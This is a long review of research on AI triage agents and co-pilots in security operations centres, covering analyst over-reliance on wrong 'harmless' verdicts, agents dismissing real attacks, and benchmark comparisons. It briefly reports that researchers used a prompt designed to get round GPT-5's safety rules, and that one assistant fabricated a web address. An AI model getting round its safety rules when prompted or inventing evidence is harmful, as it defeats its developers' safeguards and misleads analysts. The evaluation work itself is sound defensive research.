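Bono took ten real phishing emails, changed the agent's verdict on each from malicious to harmless, and attached the agent's justification for a similar but harmless email. For example, an attack that impersonated Microsoft 365 came with the explanation for a genuine Microsoft 365 message. Bono also prepared five harmless emails with wrong malicious verdicts, and checked that none of the fifteen justifications obviously contradicted its email.

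The 167 participants were security analysts from outside Microsoft, and 58 of them had more than three years' experience. Bono assigned them at random to three groups.

| Group | Analysts | Order of emails | AI verdicts and reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 52 | Random | Hidden |
| Aware | 56 | "Malicious" verdicts first | Shown |
| Blind | 59 | "Malicious" verdicts first | Hidden |

Each analyst judged 25 emails. The agent's verdicts were correct on four attacks and 19 harmless emails, and wrong on one attack and one harmless email. Analysts could open screenshots, the email's text, a list of its links and safe copies of attachments. They then chose "malicious" or "not malicious" and could not go back.

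Analysts earned four points for correctly identifying an attack and one for correctly identifying a harmless email. Those who finished in good faith received $35 to $85, depending on their combined rank for speed and accuracy. Microsoft told the Aware group that the agent's malicious verdicts were about 80% correct and its harmless verdicts about 95% correct. These figures exactly matched the agent's accuracy in the queue, where four out of five malicious verdicts and 19 out of 20 harmless verdicts were correct.

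### Productivity and accuracy

Bono's headline results are for a workflow that no participant used. In Microsoft's product, the agent closes the emails it considers harmless, and analysts review only the rest. Bono estimated this workflow's effect by combining the Aware group's decisions on the emails the agent labelled malicious with the agent's own decisions on the others.

| | Control | With a perfect agent | With an agent at 80% precision and recall |
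|---|---|---|---|
| Precision | 42% | 100% | 88% |
| Recall | 79% | 88% | 70% |
| F1 score | 0.53 | 0.93 | 0.77 |
| Attacks found per minute, relative to Control | 1 | 6.5 | 5.0 |

The F1 score combines precision and recall into one number. The last row applies when about 12% of reported emails are malicious, as in Bono's sample. When 20% were malicious and the agent had 80% precision and recall, analysts found attacks 3.1 times as fast as the Control group.

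Bono attributes 83% of the largest productivity gain to removing the harmless emails, and 17% to the agent's verdicts and explanations. Much of the gain is simple arithmetic, because when 12% of emails are malicious, an analyst who receives only those sees more than eight times as many attacks per email. The 100% precision is also automatic, since an analyst who sees only attacks can't raise a false alarm.

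Attacks found per analyst minute is also an incomplete measure of a security tool, because it doesn't count attacks that the agent closes by mistake. The imperfect agent closes one attack in five before analysts see it, but this doesn't lower its score. The score drops from 6.5 to 5.0 because the agent wrongly passes harmless emails to analysts.

The missed attacks show up in recall, which was 70% with the imperfect agent and 79% in the Control group. After adjusting for experience, Bono estimated a loss of four percentage points, which was not statistically significant, and concluded that the productivity gains came without any loss of protection. That conclusion is too strong, because Bono had asked whether recall would stay within about three points of manual work, and an estimated loss of four points with wide uncertainty does not show that it did.

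### What happened when the verdict was wrong

The Aware group judged the whole queue, including the emails that Microsoft's product would normally close, so its results show how analysts responded to each kind of verdict.

| Agent's verdict | Aware analysts who agreed | Control analysts who reached the same answer | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious, correctly | 88% | 82% | 6 points |
| Malicious, wrongly | 54% | 48% | 6 points |
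| Harmless, correctly | 86% | 65% | 21 points |
| Harmless, wrongly | 46% | 17% | 29 points |

Only the two differences for harmless verdicts were statistically significant. Each analyst saw one attack with a wrong harmless verdict, so the 46% is about 26 of 56 people and the 17% is about nine of 52. A rough calculation puts the true difference between 12 and 46 percentage points.

The Aware group sometimes overruled the AI's harmless verdicts. It flagged 60% fewer of the truly harmless emails in that part of the queue than the Control group did, but caught only 35% fewer of the attacks. The group averages give a d′ (a measure of how well people tell attacks from harmless activity) of about 1.3 for the Control group and 1.2 for the Aware group. Analysts who saw a harmless verdict seem to have been nearly as good at telling the two apart, but to have needed more evidence before calling an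 email malicious.

### Was that too much trust?

Only one of the 20 emails that the agent marked harmless was an attack (5%), so some deference to its verdicts was reasonable. The trial's scoring makes it possible to calculate how much. The table shows the average result for those 20 emails.

| Behaviour | Harmless emails flagged | Attacks caught | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accept every harmless verdict | 0 | 0 | 19.0 |
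| Judge as the Aware group did | 2.7 | 0.54 | 18.5 |
| Judge as the Control group did | 6.7 | 0.83 | 15.7 |

By this standard, the Aware group did not defer too much. Analysts who accepted every "harmless" verdict without checking it would have scored slightly higher and finished sooner, which also raised pay. The signal-detection formula gives a similar result. With a 5% chance of attack, a four-to-one reward and a sensitivity (d′) of 1.3, an analyst following the best policy would miss about 70% of these attacks.

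However, a ratio of four to one gives little weight to a missed attack. Ignoring the agent, as the Control group in effect did, would have caught 0.29 more attacks than the Aware group but raised four more needless flags. That is the better choice if a missed attack is more than about 14 times as harmful as a needless flag. Many organisations would put the ratio well above that, since a needless flag may waste a few minutes and a stolen password can lead to ransomware. The 46% was therefore no higher than the accuracy figures and the scoring justified, but the same behaviour would be too trusting in a SOC where misses are very harmful.

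### Why analysts deferred to only one kind of verdict

The figures that Microsoft gave the Aware group explain part of the difference, because analysts should trust a verdict that is 95% reliable more than one that is 80% reliable. They can't explain all of it, because the group trusted the malicious verdicts less than it should have. Under the trial's scoring, flagging an email raised the expected score if the chance of an attack was above 20%, so analysts should have accepted almost every malicious verdict. Accepting all five would have earned 16 points, whereas the Aware group averaged about 14.5.

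They spent about 2.8 minutes on each malicious email, compared with 1.9 in the Control group. (The paper labels these times as seconds, but as minutes they add up to its total of about 50 minutes for the queue.) Bono takes this as evidence that analysts were not accepting malicious verdicts without checking them.

A malicious verdict may be easier to check than a harmless one. In one explanation, the agent cites a fake DocuSign notice with a link to a suspicious domain, which an analyst can look up. For a harmless verdict, the agent mostly reports that it found nothing wrong, so the analyst has no single fact to check.

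Language models show a similar pattern when they audit code. In *Trusting the Tool*, Liu and Gao (2026) gave models notes from a code-analysis program, some of them false. A false assurance that the code contained a safety check lowered detection of real vulnerabilities by up to 19 percentage points. A false warning that the check was missing never significantly reduced accuracy, because the models tended to look for the check and find it. This suggests that false reassurance may be harder for any reader to catch than a false warning, although these results come from models, not people.

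The order of the emails could also have mattered. The Aware group first saw the five emails that the agent had labelled malicious, before it had much experience of the agent. The wrongly cleared attack was then among 19 harmless emails, so attacks made up 5% of that part of the queue, compared with 20% of the Control group's shuffled queue. The prevalence effect alone might therefore have led the Aware group to miss more attacks. The Blind group saw the emails in the same order without the verdicts, so its miss rate would help to separate the prevalence effect from the influence of the verdicts, but Bono doesn't report it.

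The difference could also be due to chance. Wrong "harmless" verdicts had an effect 23 points larger than wrong "malicious" ones, but the margin of error on that gap is about 25 points because there were so few planted errors. There is therefore stronger evidence that analysts deferred to "harmless" verdicts than that they deferred only to those.

### How planted errors differ from real ones

Bono planted attacks that the agent had correctly recognised. Attacks that an agent really misses would probably be harder to spot, so analysts might well miss more than 17% of them even without seeing a verdict. It is less clear how much a wrong verdict would raise that rate. A real agent's justification would fit the email better than a borrowed one and might be more persuasive, but it might also mention a detail that makes the analyst suspicious.

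The participants judged another company's mail, so they knew less that could help them check the agent's opinion. Someone at Microsoft, for example, might know that a certain supplier never sends invoices by link. The session also lasted only about an hour. Analysts who used the agent for months might check it less as they got used to it, or more after one bad miss.

Bono excluded 13 people who scored below 40%, including three from the Aware group and four from the Control group. If the score was the share of correct answers, this rule could have removed people who were merely very suspicious, since someone who flagged every email would catch every attack but score only 20%. But the exclusions are too few to explain the main result, because the gap would still be about 21 points even if the three excluded Aware analysts had caught the planted attack and the four excluded Control analysts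 had missed it.

The trial's sponsor, Microsoft, also had an interest in the outcome because it sells the agent. Bono works for Microsoft, and the paper uses the 46% to support the product's practice of closing "harmless" emails without human review, on the grounds that analysts would mostly agree with the agent anyway.

### From false alarms to missed attacks

Practitioners worry about this kind of mistake. For *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks*, Thurner, Jost and colleagues (2026) interviewed 25 people from 17 organisations between January 2025 and April 2026. Seven were analysts, and the others were engineers, managers and people who test defences by simulating attacks. All had used large language models.

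In almost every interview, participants rated over-reliance highest among five risks of using these models in a SOC. They rated it above hallucination (the model making things up), mainly because over-reliance could let a real attack through. "We went from chasing ghosts to missed attacks," said one security chief, whose SOC already used a language model to triage impossible-travel alerts.

A SOC manager described how over-reliance could develop. People use a model in everyday life and find that it works, so they start using it for security too. One day they skip a review, nothing goes wrong, and they skip the next one. A few participants admitted they did not always check a model's output. They blamed habit, time pressure and fatigue, and some said analysts feel less accountable when they share a decision with a machine.

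The ranking is weaker evidence than the trial because the researchers supplied the list of risks, including a definition of over-reliance that mentioned reduced human oversight. Over-reliance and hallucination are also hard to rank separately because, as one engineer pointed out, trusting a model too much does no immediate harm while the model is right, and a hallucination does less damage if somebody catches it. Thurner and colleagues acknowledge that people may have overstated how carefully they check.

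Most participants wanted language models to lean towards false positives, so that a person would make the final check. That would bring back some of the false alarms that SOCs adopted AI to escape, though false alarms have not gone away. Help Net Security's *The best defense against AI attacks* (2026) reports a SANS survey of 536 security and IT professionals, in which 63% saw significant shortcomings in how AI detects or responds to threats. The main complaints included false positives and confident but wrong answers.

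### Other experiments on deference

If trust builds through use, an AI's early performance should affect how closely people check it later. *Calibrating Trust in AI-Driven Cyber Defences* (Malamas and Koutras, 2026) reports this pattern in a simulated SOC. Participants who first saw a run of correct recommendations often began accepting almost everything, while those who saw an early mistake kept checking and overriding the tool even after it improved.

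The finding is plausible, but the evidence for it is poor. The paper gives no sample size or effect sizes in its methods and results, and some participants were not professional analysts. It also states that all participants saw the same alerts in the same order, with the same system behaviour, so it is unclear how only some of them could have seen an early mistake, though perhaps only some noticed it.

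People also readily accept an AI's suggestions in security competitions, where they solve hacking puzzles against the clock. *Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions* (2026) found that participants rejected fewer than 1% of the commands an AI suggested after reviewing them. They took a median of 14 seconds to approve or carry out the next steps it proposed. Beforehand, they said they planned to work with the AI step by step, but they more often handed it whole tasks. But the low rejection rate doesn't show that they accepted many bad commands, and a bad command in a competition usually only wastes time.

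Thurner and colleagues' participants expected inexperienced analysts to be the most trusting. *Human-Centered Explainability in AI-Enhanced UI Security Interfaces* (Rajhans, 2026), a study of 12 analysts and 12 graduate students by a manager at the security company Palo Alto Networks, provides some support for this. Novices tended to over-trust explanations written in fluent prose. But novices may also have the most to gain from the advice. *Bridging Expertise Gaps* (Tariq, Singh and colleagues, 2025), a study of 58 participants that focused on helping non-experts, found that working with a language model reduced false positives when people judged phishing emails and false negatives when they looked for intrusions.

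In Microsoft's trial, analysts with less than a year's experience caught a larger share of attacks than their seniors, by eight or nine percentage points. Bono thinks this is because junior analysts spend more of their time on reported phishing. Practice at the task may therefore protect analysts from mistakes better than years in the job, though Bono does not report whether the juniors were also better at resisting the AI's verdict when it wrongly called an attack harmless.

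None of these studies shows that analysts defer to an AI *because* it is a machine. Analysts might trust a colleague who was right 95% of the time just as much, and Microsoft's trial had no group that received the same verdicts from a person. *Algorithm Perception When Using Threat Intelligence in Vulnerability Risk Assessment* (2026) compared human and AI recommendations, but it measured how biased they seemed, not whether people followed wrong ones. Participants saw the two as equally biased, and saw a recommendation as more biased when they disagreed with it.

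## How often do AI agents dismiss real attacks?

In published tests, triage agents have dismissed between 0% and 91% of real attacks. The rate depends on how the agent investigates, which language model it runs on, what evidence it can access and which attacks the testers chose. Most of the tests used staged attacks, so their figures don't reliably predict what an agent would miss in a working SOC.

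### How a triage agent investigates an alert

A triage agent is a program that repeatedly calls a language model and lets it use search tools. Eilertsen, Mavroeidis and Grov (2026), in *Towards Agentic Investigation of Security Alerts*, built a simple one. It starts with an alert that says only "Suspicious behaviour" and with half an hour of logs from a web server, and then works through these steps:

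1. A fixed query counts the events and lists the most common alert types and addresses.
2. The model reads the alert and this overview, then picks up to four ready-made database queries. It can also write one of its own, and it chooses keywords to look for in the text logs.
3. Ordinary software runs the searches and limits how much they return.
4. A second call to the model summarises the results.
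5. A third call gives a verdict of malicious, benign or uncertain, or asks for another round of searches. The agent stops after two rounds.

In one run, the searches returned 286 failed logins for the user "daryl", all from one address, and the agent judged the alert malicious.

Other agents have more tools. According to Ndichu and colleagues, these agents can look up the history of a user or machine, check addresses and files against threat-intelligence services' records of known malicious ones, and run a suspicious file in isolation to see what it does. The agent then closes the alert or escalates it to an analyst. An attacker may control much of the text the agent reads, such as web requests and file names.

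### Five common designs on the same alerts

*From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues, 2026) compares five common ways of organising such an agent. Its benchmark, ALERT-BENCH, replays four days of recorded logs from a staged attack through a working SIEM. The researchers used 1,247 of the resulting alerts, 225 of which came from the attack. Each agent received one alert at a time and had to search the SIEM for any further information. All five designs used GPT-4.1, which OpenAI released in April 2025.

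Some of the counts below are worked out from the paper's totals and accuracy scores.

| Design | How it reaches a verdict | Attacks missed (of 225) | Harmless alerts escalated (of 1,022) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct-Prompt | Makes up to three searches, then decides | 91 (40.4%) | 1 |
| Self-Refine | Investigates, then criticises and revises its own verdict | 115 (51%) | 65 |
| ReAct | Chooses each search in light of the last result | 116 (52%) | 15 |
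| Self-Consistency | Runs three ReAct investigations and takes a majority vote | 122 (54%) | 3 |
| Chain-of-Verification | Investigates, then writes and answers questions to check its verdict | 158 (70.2%) | 69 |

Direct-Prompt, the simplest design, performed best and cost the least to run. Chain-of-Verification processed more than six times as much text per alert and missed far more attacks. Direct-Prompt was right about 93% of all alerts, but it still dismissed two in five attacks, and about one in 12 of the alerts it closed was an attack.

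The designs often missed different attacks. Of the 225 attacks, all five designs missed 26 and all five caught 32. If a SOC had run all five and escalated an alert whenever any of them did, it would have caught 199 attacks (88%), but it would also have escalated 143 alerts needlessly. The evidence needed to recognise most of the attacks was therefore available to the agents, and their failures had a lot to do with how they looked for it and read it.

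### What went wrong in the investigations

Tsegai and colleagues went through the records of all 6,235 investigations and found three recurring faults.

The agents tended to treat an empty search as evidence that the alert was harmless. ReAct dismissed 99% of attacks when none of its searches returned a record, compared with 30% when at least one did. But an empty result may only mean that the agent searched for the wrong thing. For example, an intruder might look for hidden pages on a web server by guessing thousands of names, one of which sets off an alert. An agent that searches the logs for that page name will find only the request that set off the alert, because nobody else has requested the page. A search for the intruder's address would turn up the other guesses.

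Dismissing an alert after finding no records is usually correct, because most alerts are harmless. Across the five designs, investigations that found no records ended in 937 correct dismissals and 211 wrong ones. But the five designs missed attacks 602 times in total, and in about two-thirds of those cases the agent had found some records and still got the verdict wrong.

Asking an agent to review its own work made its verdicts less accurate. Self-Refine corrected 16 wrong verdicts but changed 79 correct ones to wrong, and Chain-of-Verification corrected 25 but changed 132 to wrong. Self-Refine mostly turned dismissals into escalations, which raised the number of needless escalations from eight to 65. Chain-of-Verification reversed many correct escalations, which reduced the number of attacks caught from 121 to 67. In 74 of the 95 verdicts that Self-Refine changed, the agent had found no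 new records and was only rereading the same evidence.

Both agents showed some ability to spot their own errors during review. About nine in ten verdicts were correct beforehand, so a reviewer who overturned verdicts at random would have been right about one time in 11. Each agent was right about one time in six. However, a review improves overall accuracy only if more than half of the changes it makes are correct.

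The agents also did not investigate more thoroughly before dismissing an alert than before escalating it. A dismissal should take more searching, because the agent has to establish that an attack is unlikely and nobody may look at the alert again. A single damning record can justify an escalation, which an analyst will review anyway. In every design, the number of searches before the two decisions differed by at most 25%, and in four of the five designs, fewer searches returned results before dismissals than before escalations. ReAct averaged less than one search that returned results before dismissing an alert.

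### A redesign with a challenger and a judge

Tsegai and colleagues then built an agent called AIDA, which splits the work among four roles. A Strategist decides what to search for and proposes a verdict. An Executor, which is ordinary software, runs the searches and records whether each one found something, found nothing or failed. An Adversary receives the proposed verdict and the evidence, but not the Strategist's reasoning, and looks for contradictions and gaps. A Judge then decides, or sends the case back for more evidence. The Judge can dismiss an alert only if there is positive evidence of a harmless explanation or the search was thorough enough to justify closing it.

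On the same 1,247 alerts and with the same model, AIDA missed seven attacks (3.1%). It escalated 18.4% of all alerts, close to the 18.0% that were attacks, and only about 12 of the escalated alerts were not attacks. It made about twice as many searches before dismissing an alert as before escalating one. Each alert took 13 seconds and cost about 11 cents.

The paper's figures suggest that the Adversary and the Judge did not cause the drop in missed attacks. The Judge overturned the Strategist 31 times, each time correctly cancelling a needless escalation. In one case, the Strategist wanted to escalate seven successful mail logins within three minutes, and the Adversary pointed out that a mail program reconnecting would look the same. The Judge never reversed the Strategist's dismissal of a real attack. In a smaller test on 300 alerts, the Strategist alone missed four of 54 attacks, as many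 as the full system. The extra roles cut needless escalations from five to one and used more than five times as much text.

Most of the improvement in missed attacks therefore probably comes from how the Strategist investigates. Its instructions address the faults found in the earlier designs almost one by one. Under these instructions, a missed attack is to be treated as far worse than a needless escalation, and the Strategist should try other searches when the first ones return little. It should not take a lack of related events as evidence of harmlessness, and for scanning, the alert's text may be the only sign of an attack. The researchers adjusted the instructions for the different roles using 170 other alerts from the same staged attack. The comparison can't rule out that Direct-Prompt would have done nearly as well with the same instructions.

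### How narrow the attacks were

Of the 225 attack alerts, 220 came from someone scanning a website, either by guessing directory names or by looking for weaknesses in WordPress, a program for running websites. Three more were scans of other services, and two concerned an intruder gaining administrator rights. AIDA caught 217 of the 220 website scans but only one of the other five attacks. Five alerts are too few to estimate a detection rate, but a SOC would least want to miss an intruder with administrator rights.

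The sample also had little variety. Two detection rules for web server errors produced 220 of the attack alerts and no harmless ones. A filter that escalated every alert from those two rules and closed the rest would have missed five attacks and raised no needless escalations, which is better than any of the agents did. However, the agents had no way to identify this pattern, and the filter would be useless on a network where harmless visitors cause the same errors.

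Missing 40% of these alerts also doesn't mean missing 40% of break-ins. In their study of a research centre's alerts, Yang and colleagues counted scans as failed attempts that an analyst could do nothing useful about. An agent that closes an alert about a routine scan may be doing what the SOC wants. The scans in ALERT-BENCH were part of a campaign that went beyond scanning, so there was more reason to escalate them, but an agent would have had to connect them to the rest of the campaign.

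Tsegai and colleagues also tried AIDA on a second staged attack, which included password cracking and data theft. Of the 337 alerts in this test, only 20 (about 6%) came from the attack. AIDA missed one of them and escalated two harmless alerts. This is encouraging, though one miss in 20 is compatible with a true miss rate between about 1% and 24%. The empty-search problem caused the miss again. The Strategist searched for a page name that occurred once in a long series of guesses and found only the original alert. The Adversary and the Judge then both agreed to close the alert.

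### Why other tests give different figures

Two other benchmarks report far fewer missed attacks than the five common designs.

In *SIR-Bench*, Begimher, Leo and colleagues (2026) tested an agent they had developed at Amazon Web Services on 794 simulated cases in cloud systems, based on 129 patterns from the company's incident records. The agent detected 97.1% of the attacks and rejected 73.4% of the false alarms. They say Tier 2 analysts typically detect 85% to 90% and reject 70% to 80%, but those figures come from SOC operations, not the same cases, so the test doesn't show that the agent is better than people.

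*Before You Hand Over the Wheel* (Jajodia, Sultana and colleagues, 2026) introduced a benchmark called SIABench. Its triage part has 135 alerts about network traffic, 55 of them real attacks, and each alert comes with a recording of the traffic.

| Test | Model | Attacks among the cases | Attacks missed | Harmless cases escalated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALERT-BENCH, five common designs | GPT-4.1 | 18% | 40–70% | 0.1–7% |
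| ALERT-BENCH, AIDA | GPT-4.1 | 18% | 3% | 1% |
| SIR-Bench | Not named | 60% | 3% | 27% |
| SIABench | GPT-5 | 41% | 5% | 0% |
| SIABench | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 41% | 2% | 9% |

The difference is partly due to the evidence each agent is given. A SIABench agent starts with the relevant recording and has to interpret it, whereas an ALERT-BENCH agent has to work out where to look. Eilertsen and colleagues tested the effect of evidence by running their agent with and without its searches. Without searches, four fairly small models never recognised the attack in 400 attempts and mostly answered "uncertain". With searches, the models recognised it in 81% to 100% of attempts and called it benign in at most 4%. Each model saw the same attack 100 times, so the test measures consistency more than skill. The most cautious model, GPT-5-mini, recognised the attack every time but answered "uncertain" whenever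 the activity was harmless, so it would save an analyst very little work.

The tasks differ too. Judging an alert correctly requires less than a full investigation, so an agent can escalate the right alert and still give the analyst an incomplete account of it. In SIR-Bench, the agent judged 97% of attacks correctly but uncovered only 42% of the facts an investigator was expected to find beyond the alert. SIABench also includes 25 incidents with a series of questions about what the attacker did. Claude Sonnet 4.5, the best model, answered about 82% of the questions correctly on average, but got every question right in only eight incidents.

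How good an agent looks depends partly on the base rate, which here is the share of cases that are attacks. When 60% of cases are attacks, an agent that leans towards escalating will miss few and seem reasonably precise. If the agents in the table kept the same error rates on 10,000 alerts, of which 100 were attacks, the SIR-Bench agent and AIDA would each catch about 97 attacks. But AIDA would escalate about 210 alerts in all, which analysts could manage, while the SIR-Bench agent would escalate about 2,700, which would be too many.

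The choice of model can matter more than any of this. Tsegai and colleagues ran AIDA on the 300-alert sample with several models that anyone can download. Gemma4 31B missed no attacks, but more than a third of its escalations were needless. Qwen3.5 9B missed 7%, the same as GPT-4.1, while GPT-OSS 120B missed 39% and Llama 3.1 8B missed 91%. The 9B Qwen model missed far fewer attacks than the 120B model despite being less than a tenth as large, so size is a poor guide. On SIABench, the older and cheaper GPT-4o-mini escalated 34 of the 80 false alarms, while GPT-5 escalated none. However, GPT-5 refused some of the benchmark's security tasks until Jajodia and colleagues used a prompt designed to get round its safety rules.

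These tests used older models. GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 date from 2025, and more capable models have replaced them. *Benchmarking and Exploring the Capabilities of LLMs for Attack Investigations* (June 2026) also used GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro as its largest models. Newer models probably miss fewer attacks, judging by the progress from GPT-4o-mini to GPT-5. But no model could identify three of AIDA's seven missed attacks without further evidence, because their log entries differed from harmless ones only in the time and a process number.

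### How little testing has used real alerts

Ndichu and colleagues reviewed 87 core studies of AI screening, of which only nine used real SOC alerts or a working deployment. One of the nine, Yang and colleagues' study, measured alerts but did not test an AI system. Only two of the 20 generative AI studies are among the nine, and both concern assistants for analysts, not triage agents. Only one of the 87 studies tested its system in more than one environment, so there is little evidence that an agent that works well in one organisation will work well in another.

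Some evaluations are also tiny. *A Survey of Agentic AI and Cybersecurity* (2026) describes a triage agent that was tested on six invented alerts and caught all four attacks it was supposed to escalate. An agent that misses a quarter of all attacks would still catch all four about a third of the time.

Chen, Long and Wang (2026) ran a more informative test in *REFINE*, using real alerts from a large company's SOC. They compared a plain agent, running on DeepSeek-V3.2, with one that had written triage instructions. Their system wrote and repeatedly revised these instructions using analysts' past decisions, and it accepted a final version only if the agent missed no threats in a sample of 100 earlier alerts. They then tested both agents on 150 later alerts of each type. The table gives averages over three runs, and the last two columns are calculated from the paper's accuracy figures.

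| Alert type | Threats among 150 alerts | Missed, plain agent | Missed, tuned agent | Harmless alerts escalated, plain agent | Harmless alerts escalated, tuned agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing | 66 | 2% | 0% | 89% | 66% |
| Suspicious programs | 60 | 23% | 19% | 32% | 24% |
| Theft of login credentials | 19 | 17% | 0% | 49% | 53% |
| Contact with an attacker's server | 5 | 0% | 0% | 12% | 2% |

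Both agents did much worse on some types of alert than on others, so a single miss rate for a whole SOC would hide large differences. The plain agent missed hardly any phishing, but mainly because it escalated nearly everything. The tuned agent missed no suspicious programs in the earlier sample but 19% of them in the later one. An agent that missed nothing in past alerts may therefore miss attacks later, even at the same company.

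Chen and colleagues also show that tuning an agent for overall accuracy can make it miss more threats. Another tuning method, GEPA, had no rule against missing threats. On the alerts about stolen credentials, it raised accuracy from 55% to 87%, but the share of threats missed rose from 17% to 51%. Only 19 of those 150 alerts were threats, so the agent gained far more accuracy by closing harmless alerts than it lost by closing real ones.

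Even this test was offline, so the agents' verdicts had no effect on what the SOC did. It also treated the analysts' own decisions to dismiss or escalate as the correct answers. If an analyst wrongly dismissed an attack and an agent did the same, the agent was marked correct, so the test measures disagreement with analysts rather than missed attacks. A live trial scored the same way would be even harder to interpret if analysts saw the agent's verdict first, because they often accept a wrong "harmless" verdict.

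## Do co-pilots make analysts more accurate or only faster?

Co-pilots make analysts faster, by roughly 30% to 60% in most studies that timed them. They also seem to make analysts more accurate when the AI is right. Nobody has yet measured whether analysts who use a co-pilot for months miss more or fewer attacks.

### What a co-pilot does on one ticket

Banstola, Al Faisal and Ou, in *Experiences of Using Agentic AI to Fill Tooling Gaps*, describe how an early version of the assistant at the university SOC handled an alert from November 2025. The alert reported that a computer on the university's network had contacted a server linked to a backdoor, a program that gives an intruder remote access. It listed internet addresses but did not identify the computer or its user. The assistant then worked through these steps:

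1. It searched the network logs and found traffic between the two addresses.
2. It looked up the server's domain on VirusTotal, where 17 of 95 antivirus engines flagged it.
3. It searched a second log system for the computer's internal address.
4. It matched that address to a device, using records of which device held which address at the time.
5. It found the device's owner in the organisation's directory.
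6. It drafted a report, which concluded that the computer was probably compromised and recommended isolating it and blocking the server.

The analyst then reads the draft, asks for more evidence if she wants it, and decides on the verdict.

Analysts also use general chatbots for smaller jobs. Singh and colleagues studied the queries that 45 analysts at one organisation sent to GPT-4. According to Ndichu and colleagues, 31% of the queries concerned understanding, analysing or writing commands, and 22% concerned writing or editing text. For example, an analyst might paste in a long, scrambled command from an alert and ask what it would do. Analysts sent an average of only about seven queries each a month. Some used the model regularly, but 41% of the interactions were one-off conversations.

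The analysts made the decisions themselves, a point that *A Sociotechnical, Practitioner-Centered Approach to Technology Adoption in Cybersecurity Operations* (2026) also takes from the study. This is only partly reassuring, because if the model wrongly explains a malicious command as a routine software update, the analyst will probably close the alert. A record of queries can't show how often this happens.

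### Fourteen months in a university SOC

Banstola and colleagues at the University of South Florida give the fullest account of a co-pilot in daily use. After the two researchers tested the assistant on their own tickets, they opened it to experienced analysts for the last four months of the 14-month study. They compared the assistant's draft with the analyst's final report on 108 tickets that six analysts handled between late April and the end of July 2026.

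Analysts reused at least some of the draft's text on 98 of the 108 tickets (91%) and all of it on 35. They agreed with the assistant's judgement less often, keeping its verdict on 72 tickets (67%) and its recommended action on 74 (69%). On the other 34, they deleted the recommendation and reported that no action was needed, but usually kept most of the evidence.

The 91% therefore measures how useful the drafts were as paperwork. Analysts chose whether to use the assistant and on which tickets, so they may have avoided those they expected it to handle badly. They hardly used it until the researchers added screenshots of the evidence, which made the drafts easier to check.

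Three analysts handled 100 of the 108 tickets. The researchers timed the work done with the assistant, but relied on the analysts' own estimates of how long tickets took by hand.

| Analyst | Tickets | Median time with assistant | Estimated time by hand | Estimated saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A2 | 42 | 9.9 minutes | 10–20 minutes | About half |
| A3 | 39 | 7.6 minutes | About 15 minutes, up to an hour if novel | About 40% |
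| A5 | 19 | 20.6 minutes | 8 minutes if routine, 20–30 if complex | 10 minutes a ticket |

Banstola and colleagues conclude that the assistant saved these three analysts 30% to 50% of their time. The figures for A2 and A3 fit that conclusion, but A5 took more than twice as long with the assistant as their own estimate for a routine ticket by hand. A5 may have chosen complex tickets or been doing other things, since the clock kept running during interruptions.

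The researchers' earlier test, on eight tickets, did time the manual work. They handled each ticket twice, once by hand and once with the assistant, and alternated which came first. They report an average time saving of about 40%, although the times they list add up to a saving of 36%.

The time saved depended heavily on which method the researchers tried first. The assistant cut the time by 56% on the four tickets they first handled by hand, but by only 4% on the four where they used the assistant first. Any second attempt is quicker because the person already knows the answer. Comparing only first attempts avoids this problem and gives averages of 15.9 minutes by hand and 10.0 minutes with the assistant, a reduction of 37%. The two averages come from different tickets, four in each group, and the researchers were testing their own tool, but the result is close to what A2 and A3 reported.

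### Seven disagreements and 38 agreements

The assistant and the analyst reached opposite verdicts on seven of the 108 tickets. Each time, the assistant had called the activity malicious and the analyst closed the ticket as benign.

Banstola and colleagues consider only one of the seven a clear error by the assistant. A Windows computer had contacted a legitimate website that shows visitors their internet address. The detection rule flags such visits because password-stealing malware also uses these sites. The alert linked to a page about one such malware program as background. The assistant reported that program as though it were on the computer, even though it had written in its draft that it had found no matching activity there.

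The researchers regard the other six as judgement calls. Five depended on how much weight to give an address's clean reputation when a detection rule had matched something malicious. In four of these, the incoming traffic came from addresses belonging to large cloud providers such as Amazon and Google. The assistant called the traffic malicious, while the analysts closed the tickets because the university's firewall had already blocked it.

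Both sides could be right about those four, since a blocked attempt is malicious but may need no response. If an analyst uses "benign" to mean "no action needed" and an AI uses "malicious" to mean "an attack was attempted", their labels will differ even if they interpret the traffic the same way.

These cases show that analysts were willing to overrule the assistant when it raised a false or unimportant alarm, but not whether they would notice if it dismissed an attack. The paper's counts imply that analysts accepted all 38 of the assistant's benign verdicts. They also closed as benign 26 of the 40 tickets it had marked uncertain and the seven on which they disagreed with it, for a total of 71.

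The study could not have revealed an attack that both the co-pilot and the analyst missed, unless the attack came to light some other way. Nobody independently re-examined the 71 tickets. The analysts had seen the co-pilot's reasoning before deciding, so their agreement was not an independent check. A ticket with a missed attack would appear in the results as one on which the co-pilot worked well.

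Banstola and colleagues acknowledge that the analysts were not independent judges of accuracy, and suggest hiring outsiders to redo some of the tickets. Even then, 71 tickets would be too few to show that missed attacks are rare. If the outsiders found none, the true rate could still be as high as about 4%, or four missed attacks a day in a SOC that closed 100 such alerts daily.

The transcripts provide some evidence that the assistant rarely made things up. The researchers recorded one fabrication in 108 tickets, a web address that appeared neither in the alert nor in any search result. The analyst discovered it by asking where the address came from. But an AI can miss an attack without inventing anything if it searches in the wrong place, finds nothing and reports that accurately, as the triage agents in Tsegai and colleagues' tests often did.

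### A randomised test with two alerts

The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry non-profit, ran a larger test that did have correct answers, reported in *Beyond the Hype* (2025). It randomly assigned 148 people with varying experience of SOC work and incident response to investigate two simulated alerts with or without Dropzone AI's product. One alert concerned access to files in Amazon's cloud storage, and the other failed logins to Microsoft Entra, a system that manages user accounts. Both alerts had already been escalated, and participants had to decide whether each one needed further action.

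Cloud Security Alliance's *SOC Analyst Fatigue* (2025) gives these results:

| Alert | Correct with AI | Correct without AI | Time saved with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon storage | 97% | 68% | 45% |
| Microsoft Entra | 85% | 63% | 61% |

The widely quoted claim that AI made analysts "22–29% more accurate" refers to the gaps of 29 and 22 percentage points in this table. If the two groups were about equal in size, both gaps are too large to be due to chance.

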